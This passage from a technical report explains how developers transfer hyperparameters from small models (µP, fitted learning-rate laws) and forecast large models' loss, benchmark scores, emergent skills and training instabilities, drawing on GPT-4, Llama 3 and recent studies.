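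Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, follow a different rule. The model looks them up, and Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that this step involves no sum over the width, so the embedding learning rate can stay the same as the width grows. The table gives the rules for each type of layer, and its last column applies them to an invented case in which the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.003.

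| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Adam learning rate | Learning rate at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant | 0.003 |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | 0.000094 |
| Output layer | 1/n² | 1/n | 0.000094 |
| Normalisation layers | does not apply | constant | 0.003 |

The width grows 32-fold, so the learning rate for the hidden layers falls 32-fold, from 0.003 to 0.000094, while the rate for the embeddings stays at 0.003. The variance of the output layer's starting weights falls by a factor of 32², or 1,024. Using 0.003 everywhere would make the hidden layers' steps 32 times too large, and using 0.000094 everywhere would make the embeddings' steps 32 times too small.

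µP also changes attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to others in the text. It compares two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Standard models divide this total by √d, which suits random lists. µP divides it by d, because training makes queries and keys line up and their products stop cancelling.

The theory covers only changes in width. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that settings also mostly carried over to deeper models, larger batches, longer sequences and longer training, although the best scale for the starting weights did not transfer well across depth. They did not expect µP to transfer settings used mainly to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step), because the best values depend on the data as well as the model's size.

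### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

Yang and colleagues call this procedure µTransfer. The developer sets up the target model according to µP, tunes a small version of it, and copies the settings to the target. They tried it on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, by testing 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The resulting model reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings from the proxy without using µP, training diverged.

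The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The proxy had the same number of layers but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, giving it about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target. The search took 7% of the compute needed to train the target once, which is enough to train the proxy about a dozen times on as much text as the target, or many more times on less text.

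Yang and colleagues judged the result comparable to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model twice as large. They published selected scores, including those for LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most sensible continuation. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | 6.7B with µTransfer | Original 6.7B | Original 13B |
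|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | none | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA | one | 69.9 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| LAMBADA | several | 74.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | none | 72.0 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| HellaSwag | one | 71.1 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| HellaSwag | several | 72.4 | 67.3 | 71.3 |

The model with transferred settings beat even the 13-billion-parameter model on five of these six measures. On LAMBADA with several worked examples, it scored 4.4 points worse than the original model of the same size, even though its loss was better.

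The comparison also had flaws, which Yang and colleagues disclosed. To rule out differences in code, they retrained GPT-3 with its original settings and got a loss of 2.03, against 1.98 with µTransfer. They later found that this baseline used a different form of attention from the µTransfer model by mistake. The µTransfer run had also diverged repeatedly until they switched to higher-precision arithmetic, which the baseline did not use. Some of the gain may come from these differences, so the size of the improvement due to µTransfer is uncertain. The settings were still good enough to use at full size, since the model trained successfully and did well.

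Tensor Programs V (2022) describes a puzzle about why tuning a small proxy model works. The proxy has to be wide enough that its best settings have stopped changing, but if it already behaved like the target, nobody would need to train the target. Widths that meet both conditions evidently exist, because the best learning rate settles at a relatively small width while the network's behaviour keeps changing as it gets wider. The paper had no theoretical explanation for this. A developer can therefore know almost exactly how to train a large model and still know too little about how it will behave to predict its hazards.

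µP did not begin as a way to save compute. *Tensor Programs V* is the fifth paper in a theoretical series, and it describes itself as the "first major practical payoff" of that work. The series began by showing that wide networks with random weights behave like a well-understood statistical object, the Gaussian process. So the research behind a profitable prediction method started well before anyone could show a profit from it. If the same holds for hazards, the absence of a method today would partly reflect which theories people chose to fund years ago.

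### Evidence that labs use µP

The strongest statement from a large commercial developer is in Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced MetaP, a technique for setting hyperparameters such as "per-layer learning rates and initialization scales". Meta reported that the chosen values transferred well across batch size, width, depth and the number of training tokens. The Llama 4 family included a model with nearly two trillion parameters, which was still in training at the time. The announcement is direct evidence that Meta relies on hyperparameter transfer, but Meta did not mention µP, publish MetaP's rules or give any measurements. MetaP is probably related to µP, judging by its name and the fact that both adjust the same quantities.

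For GPT-4, the evidence is circumstantial. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) noticed in *u-μP* that OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references but never cites it in the text. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) has ten authors, according to the bibliography of Lingle's *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), and five of them appear in OpenAI's credits for GPT-4: Igor Babuschkin, David Farhi, Jakub Pachocki, Nick Ryder and Szymon Sidor. All five worked on the model's optimisation and architecture. Pachocki led the optimisation work, with Sidor as his deputy, and Farhi managed the optimisation team.

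OpenAI therefore had people who knew µP in positions to apply it. It also wrote that it had developed optimisation methods that behaved very predictably across scales, which it needed to forecast GPT-4's loss. But it withheld the details of GPT-4's training, and these methods may not have included µP. The evidence for xAI's Grok is even weaker. Blake and colleagues found multipliers in its published code that suggest µP.

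The evidence is clearer for developers who publish their methods. According to Blake and colleagues, several open projects have adopted µP. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with transferred learning rates have reached at least 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek described an alternative to µP in 2024, a fitted rule for the learning rate. It is safe to conclude that large developers set learning rates from small models, but much less safe to conclude that most of them use µP.

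### Where the theory falls short

Blake and colleagues report that Lingle applied µP directly to text-generating models and did not get reliable transfer across widths. They traced the discrepancy to the original tests. In many of their small experiments, Yang and colleagues had kept the learning rate constant and trained on a small dataset for many passes, so the models were memorising it. When Blake and colleagues used a more typical setup, modelled on Meta's Llama, the best learning rate again changed with width.

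Two changes restored the transfer. The first removed the trainable parameters from the normalisation layers, which keep the model's internal values at a steady size. The second made the strength of weight decay independent of the learning rate. Neither change follows from the original rules, so a developer who had read only the 2022 paper could have applied µP correctly and still chosen a poor learning rate for a large run.

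In May 2026 Kalra and Barkeshli asked why µP works at all, given that its derivation makes assumptions that real training runs violate:

- The theory lets the width grow without limit while the number of training steps stays fixed. Real runs have many more steps than units of width, and in compute-optimal training the number of steps grows as the square of the width.
- It assumes that weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the network. Measurements show that they line up poorly early in training and never completely.
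- It assumes a fixed amount of data, whereas developers usually give larger models more text.

To find out which rules matter, they listed four differences between µP and the standard settings: the learning rate of the embeddings, the starting variance of the output layer, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, and the scaling of attention. They then trained models with all 16 combinations of these settings at widths from 128 to 2,048. For each, they measured how well a simple formula described the loss, whether errors in the learning rate mattered more or less as models widened, and how low the final loss would become.

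µP and the standard settings were surprisingly similar on most of these measures, but training under the standard settings was less stable, and the formula's error was about three times as large. Raising the embeddings' learning rate to the µP level removed the instability and brought the standard settings level with µP on all three measures. Lowering it in µP brought the instability back. The early part of training mattered most. When they slowed the embeddings down partway through a µP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the gap was larger the earlier they did it.

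Kalra and Barkeshli reasonably conclude from their experiments that the full set of µP rules is excessive. However, their standard settings already divide the learning rate by the width in every layer, unlike the defaults in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their corrected version lowers the rate for the hidden and output layers as the model widens but keeps the embedding rate fixed. Those are µP's main learning-rate rules, so the study simplifies the method more than it refutes it. The remaining rules also can't all be safely added or dropped one at a time, since doing either with only the attention-scaling rule made transfer fragile.

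The experiments stopped at about 1 billion parameters, used one dataset and ran each configuration once. The rule for embeddings is also less settled than the result suggests. Blake and colleagues got better scaling when they set the embeddings' learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the width. In the example with widths of 256 and 8,192, that rule would lower the rate from 0.003 to about 0.0005, while Kalra and Barkeshli would leave it at 0.003.

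### Fitted learning rates against derived ones

The alternative is to fit a scaling law to the learning rate, as with the loss. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, January 2026) compared this approach with µTransfer on larger models than earlier studies of the question had used. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less compute to run than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

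For the fitted rule, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each, at a range of learning rates. Plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, the losses for each model lay close to a parabola, whose lowest point gave the best rate. To avoid training every model for longer, they extrapolated the losses to 500 billion tokens with a power law. The best learning rates then followed

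η ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35,

where η is the learning rate, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Tripling the size of the model lowers the best rate by about 22%, and ten times as much text lowers it by about 55%. The original µP rules contain no term for the amount of text.

For µTransfer, they tuned the learning rate and starting weights of a 2-billion-parameter proxy and adjusted them with published extensions of µP. They then used both methods to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase of training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, with the fitted rate and 42.2% with µTransfer. On a Chinese equivalent, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

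Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to changes in model design since 2022. Many models now use QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys before attention compares them. With QK-Norm, the internal values of their standard models did not grow out of control as width increased. When they left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width, much as Yang and colleagues had described. QK-Norm had therefore already removed part of the problem that µP was meant to solve. Zhou and colleagues also searched for a separate best learning rate for each part of the model, which lowered the loss by no more than 0.01.

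This last result seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli, who found that the embeddings' learning rate was critical. The range of widths may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant while the parameter count grew about fivefold, so their widest model was probably less than twice as wide as their narrowest. Kalra and Barkeshli varied the width 16-fold, and a wrong scaling rule can do much more harm over that range. Differences in architecture may also matter, and the two studies do not show which cause is more important.

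The comparison is a real but limited setback for µTransfer. A gain of one or two points on two tests is modest. The µTransfer runs also combined rules from several papers, covering mixtures of experts, depth, weight decay and the length of training, so an error in any one rule would count against the whole combination. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of learning-rate schedule and architecture, and did not determine how far either method can extrapolate. Their largest target had only four times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit.

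Badly set-up small runs can also distort a fitted rule's exponents, as they did with OpenAI's 2020 law. µP's exponents avoid this problem because they are derived by calculation, but they can be wrong for a model that differs from the one in the calculation, and developers often change their models' designs.

### Extending the rules

One way to address these problems is to redo the derivation for new designs. Chickering and colleagues did this in May 2026 for grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 and many other models use to save memory. In this design, several queries share one key and one value, so in effect the model repeats the same block of weights r times. Chickering and colleagues found that the original µP failed to transfer learning rates between models with different amounts of sharing.

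The failure was hard to see in advance because the original version passed the usual test of a µP implementation, which checks that the values inside the network stay the same size as it grows. Chickering and colleagues found the fault only when they examined the weight matrices. Repeated blocks carry less independent information than a full matrix, so the usual calculation of how large an update should be no longer holds. Their new rule multiplies the learning rate for keys and values by (1 + √r)/2. This factor is 1 with no sharing (r = 1) and 1.5 with four queries to each key (r = 4). The rule improved transfer, but the results were still noisy, and they advise caution when moving between models with different values of r.

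Another response is to combine the two approaches. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao used µP to adjust the learning rate for the model's width and a fitted law to adjust it for the amount of training text. Kakao planned to train a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 10 trillion tokens.

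They first checked the µP step. With standard settings, the best learning rate shifted as they widened a small model, but with µP it stayed the same up to eight times the width, from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters. They tried only nine learning rates, some of them a factor of three apart, so they would have missed a small drift. In a longer test, the best learning rates for models with 5.6 billion and 20.7 billion parameters matched closely at every stage up to 100 billion tokens.

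For the second step, they trained a proxy one quarter as wide as the target on about 500 billion tokens, using five learning rates. They estimated the best rate every 10 billion tokens, fitted a straight line to the estimates on a logarithmic plot, and extended it to 10 trillion tokens, which gave a rate of 0.000385. The line fitted well, but the estimates all came from the same five runs and covered only 255 billion to 502 billion tokens, a factor of two. The forecast extended the line by a factor of 20, and a good fit over so short a range is weak evidence that the line stays straight that far.

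Kim and colleagues state that the final run took about 98 times as much compute as the proxy runs combined. But applying the usual formula, C ≈ 6ND, to the active parameters gives about 5 × 10²² operations for the five proxy runs and 10²⁴ for the target, a ratio of about 20. Tuning therefore probably used closer to 5% of the final run's compute than 1%, which is still much less than one extra attempt at full size would use.

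The 155-billion-parameter model trained without loss spikes and scored well against models of similar size. This suggests that its learning rate was not far too high, which would probably have made training unstable. The rate could still have been somewhat too low, because the loss rises only gradually below the best rate, and a model can train smoothly while learning less than it could. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that 0.000385 was the best choice. They would have had to train the model several more times at different learning rates, which the method is meant to avoid.

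## Forecasting the loss and test scores of GPT-4 and Llama 3

A developer can check a forecast of the final loss as soon as the training run ends, but may never learn whether it predicted the best learning rate correctly. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss and how often the model would write working code. Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a science test. Both companies reported that their forecasts were close to the actual results. Later research suggests that the test-score forecasts were favourable cases and that downstream capabilities remain hard to predict.

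### GPT-4's final loss

To forecast GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI could therefore use the forecast to check whether the run was going to plan, but not to decide whether to start it. Extensive tuning of a model this large was "not feasible", so OpenAI had built training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale. A final loss well above the forecast would have suggested that something in those methods had failed.

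An example with invented constants shows how far such a forecast has to reach. Let C be compute as a fraction of the target's, and suppose the small runs give

L(C) = 0.25 × C^−0.1 + 1.

A proxy model with a millionth of the target's compute would have a loss of about 2.00, and one with a ten-thousandth would have a loss of 1.63. The forecast for the target, at C = 1, is 1.250. If noise in the small runs had changed the fitted exponent to −0.09, but the curve still passed through the largest proxy model and had the same floor, the forecast would be 1.274, only 2% higher. On the true curve, though, a model reaches a loss of 1.274 with 40% of the planned compute.

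OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy". It published a graph but did not give a number for the error. It also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. If the forecast was as accurate as the graph suggests, it was impressive, because it extrapolated over a range of compute about fifty times wider than DeepMind's for Chinchilla.

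An accurate loss forecast does not show that the developer chose the best way to train the model. If models have too many parameters and too little training text, their losses can still follow a smooth curve. A developer can then predict the loss well without noticing that a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

### Forecasting working code

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a correct program. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the results over a group of problems, and found that the average roughly followed a power law:

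−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k,

where α and k are positive constants fitted to smaller models. To see what this implies, suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a thousandth of the target's compute, and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase. It will be 1.37 for the target. The typical pass rate, meaning the geometric mean, therefore rises from 1.8% to 25%. A skill that looks almost absent in the small model becomes fairly common in the large one, although the trend underneath is smooth.

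The HumanEval forecast used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

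Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable because very low pass rates are difficult to measure. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a good estimate of its pass rate requires tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI restricted its fits to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough tries. The method therefore could not predict performance on problems that the small models could not solve at all, where a large model might show a new skill.

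The forecast quantity, the average log pass rate, also differs from the average pass rate that most people would recognise as a score. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems has the same average log pass rate as one with 30% on both, but their average pass rates are 50% and 30%. OpenAI's forecast therefore did not directly predict GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67%.

OpenAI also gave an example of a misleading trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted a further drop, but accuracy rose with GPT-4.

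### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Before training the largest Llama 3 model, Meta wanted to know its benchmark scores as well as its best size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a method with two steps:

1. Meta plotted training compute against the likelihood that small models gave to the correct answers in a benchmark. It fitted a straight line to the (normalised) negative log-likelihood and extended it to the planned compute.
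2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that likelihood to accuracy, and read off the score that the predicted likelihood implied.

The likelihood is useful because it can improve before accuracy does. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 5% to 15% but still assigns 50% to a wrong answer, its accuracy on that question stays at zero. The first step can capture this progress, and the second estimates when it will lead to correct answers.

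The first step used only the small runs from Meta's sizing experiments. The second also used Llama 2, Meta's previous generation, which had trained on a different mix of text. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1/45 of the target's compute, while the largest of the small runs used about 1/3,800. Meta therefore had to extrapolate the likelihood a long way, but it could check the link between likelihood and accuracy on models much larger than the small runs. A developer with no earlier generation of models would find the second step harder.

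Meta illustrated the method on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. It called the forecast "quite accurate" and said the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, but did not give the size of the error. One benchmark is not much evidence that the method works in general. But Meta used a similar method to choose its mix of training data, so it evidently trusted such forecasts enough to act on them.

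### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Even an exact forecast of the probability a model assigns to the right answer may not be enough to predict its multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option.

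Schaeffer and his colleagues examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks to find where predictability is lost. For each question, they measured how closely a score followed training compute across the models in a family. The first score was the log probability of the correct answer, among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, which made the score depend on the wrong options too. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they converted the probabilities into right or wrong answers.

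Averaging over many questions does not necessarily solve the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another makes no difference if both are much less probable than the right answer, but it can change the result if one is nearly as probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as models grew, so it may be possible to forecast the probabilities of wrong options too. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

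Meta's successful forecast was also on ARC Challenge. The two findings are compatible because Meta predicted a total score and did not need to know which questions Llama 3 would get right. Meta could also use the Llama 2 models to estimate how likelihood translated into accuracy at larger scales.

On many other tasks, even the total score does not improve smoothly with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, results were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or stayed flat before jumping.

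Details of the experiment could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one study but not in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. On a reading-comprehension test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Some of the irregularity may therefore reflect poor measurement. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while a study with a wider range did show one. Lourie, Hu and Cho call downstream scaling laws unreliable under current practice, but say that better techniques may make them reliable.

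Loss still indicates a good deal about capability. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore use a loss forecast to predict which existing model a new one will resemble. This helps little if the new model will have a lower loss than any before it, because there is no existing model to compare it with.

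### Skills that small models lack

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still scores no better than chance. Researchers call a skill emergent if models show no sign of it below some scale and begin to improve above it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that scale using only models that had not reached it.

Their method relies on finetuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Finetuned models began to improve at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, so the skill appeared in weaker models. More finetuning examples moved the starting point further. Snell and colleagues described performance as

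performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which the skill emerges, B is performance before that point, and A sets how fast it improves afterwards. They then fitted a curve showing how E changed with the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

In this formula, C is a fitted constant, not compute. To predict when a model would acquire the skill without finetuning, they extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

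They fitted the curves to partly trained models with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 in loss of the true one. The result is useful, but 0.1 is not a small margin. By DeepMind's formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differed by only about 0.05, though that figure is for different text.

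The method could forecast only a short way ahead. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the skill first appeared. On the other two tasks, it needed models trained with about half. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far less than the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which concerned problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

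They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the skill would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained a Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested.

Other researchers had argued in 2023 that emergence is mostly an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks smooth when measured by the probability of the correct answer. OpenAI's success in forecasting pass rates supports this for some tasks. But Snell and colleagues still saw abrupt improvement on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a probability-based measure. Even where a smoother measure exists, users may not learn from it what they want to know, such as whether a program will run.

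### Better forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent case for predictability comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute, without Meta's intermediate step. They argue that using two steps compounds the errors of each. Their formula is

−log(Q) = A / C^α,

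where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, alongside a more flexible formula whose slope can change partway along the curve. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for six of their twelve benchmarks and for all twelve together.

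| Benchmark | Task | Simple power law | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying a missing last word | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

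An average error of 2 points would be good enough for many plans, but it is about as large as the difference Zhou and colleagues found between two ways of setting the learning rate. A developer could not reliably use a forecast this accurate to tell which of the two would score higher. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, and a forecaster would have had to choose between them before seeing the results. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from their fits any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so they show that accuracy can be predictable once a skill has appeared but do not address when the skill will appear.

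Forecasts become less reliable as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target grows. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a pass-rate law like OpenAI's on maths problems, using the Pythia family of open models. They repeatedly fitted the law to models trained with less compute and predicted the pass rate of the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With smaller models alone, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

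OpenAI claimed to have extrapolated successfully over a factor of at least 1,000. It had designed its training methods to scale predictably, whereas Schaeffer and Levi's team had to use models that others had trained. Many of the team's data points also came from partly trained models. Measuring models partway through their learning-rate schedules contributed to the error in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law. These differences may explain why OpenAI could extrapolate further, but nobody outside the company can check this without its data.

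The same Pythia study also predicted pass rates from the probability that a model gave to a correct worked solution, instead of from compute. The constants in this relationship stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer planning a new model would first have to predict the probability it would give to those solutions.

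Patel, Reddy and colleagues also started from worked solutions in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). They gave a model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and recorded its confidence at each token and how highly it ranked the token that came next. They combined these measurements into a score and used it to rank 18 existing models on difficult tests in maths, science and programming. The rank correlation with the models' true performance averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

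This approach can also save a developer money before a large run. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Their rankings were as accurate as rankings based on the small models' own test scores, but took about 10,000 times less compute. They only needed to put the datasets in the right order, which is easier than predicting the score itself.

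Some of the best forecasts depend on data from a run in progress. Patel and colleagues roughly halved the error in forecasts across an 18-fold range of compute, but they extrapolated from early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. A developer could use either method to stop a disappointing run early, but not to decide whether to start one.

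Most of these forecasts also concern the model after its initial training on text but before post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can make models with similar training compute perform very differently. A company could therefore predict the results of initial training accurately and still misjudge how well its final product will perform.

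Developers have good reason to want reliable forecasts of test scores, which would let them choose training data with small models, avoid disappointing runs and tell investors what the next model would do. They can also check these forecasts safely and at little expense, unlike many forecasts of dangerous skills. The difficulty of predicting even these harmless, valuable skills supports the epistemic explanation. The evidence is biased, though, because it comes mostly from published work on fairly small models, and a company with a better method would have a commercial reason to keep it secret. Developers may also have put less effort into predicting individual skills because an accurate loss forecast is often enough to justify a large run.

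### OpenAI's plan to register predictions

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that accurately predicting future capabilities was important for safety. It planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI had registered its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training was complete, so the plan called for earlier forecasts of more skills.

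The public sources described here do not show whether OpenAI followed through. The 2023 statement did not commit OpenAI to publishing its predictions, so the company could have registered them privately. In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues cited the GPT-4 forecast as their example of OpenAI's work on predicting test scores, which is at most weak evidence that OpenAI had published nothing comparable since.

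## Predicting training instabilities from small models

Forecasts of loss and test scores assume that training goes smoothly, but some runs go wrong. The loss may jump and then recover, which engineers call a loss spike, or climb and stay high, which they call divergence. Both waste compute and time, so developers have a strong incentive to predict them.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the team behind the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. A rise of 0.5 means the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about 40%. In one set of four runs that differed only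 in their random seed, two diverged, so in practice a forecast for a single run can only be a probability.

One cause of spikes is overshooting. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly ½hx², where x is the distance from the bottom and h measures how sharply the valley curves. A training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. Each step ends closer to the bottom if ηh is below 2, but further away and on the opposite side if ηh is above 2. With η = 0.95 and h = 3, each step multiplies the distance by 1.85 and the loss by about 3.4.

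Overshooting can also end by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a two-parameter model whose loss valley is steep at one end and gentle at the other. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the bouncing carries the model towards the gentle end. It settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2/0.95, or 2.11. Real models have billions of parameters and more complicated optimisers, so this example only suggests why many loss spikes subside without intervention.

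### Restarts and skipped data

For years developers dealt with spikes only after they happened. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, Google's team saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. To recover from a spike, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it.

Skipping text makes sense if the text caused the spike. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. But in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average only delayed the spikes. The paper concludes that the instability lay in the model's parameters and optimiser state.

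Meta's team had similar trouble in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, and published the run's logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints using two warning signs that had accompanied the divergences. One was a collapse in the loss scalar, a multiplier that stops tiny gradients from being rounded to zero. The other was a jump in the size of the final layer's internal values.

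They also tried other remedies during the run. Lowering the limit on gradient size helped early on. The model stopped improving when they switched to a simpler optimiser, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scalar helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Separately, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts.

Zhang and colleagues had already left out parts of a public text collection, partly because those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in smaller models with 1.3 billion parameters. This did not prevent the divergences at 175 billion parameters. The learning rate may have contributed. They had generally lowered the rate for larger models, reaching 0.00008 at 66 billion parameters, but started the largest model at 0.00012.

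### Making small models fail

Small models often train without trouble at settings that cause large ones to fail. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that small models fail in the same ways as large ones when trained at higher learning rates, so researchers can study these failures without very expensive runs.

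The researchers trained models of many sizes at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each size, they calculated the average gap between each run's final loss and the best loss, capping each run's loss at that of an untrained model. They call this average learning-rate sensitivity. If a model's best loss is 3.0 and its untrained loss is 10.4, two completely failed runs out of seven add 2.1 to its sensitivity.

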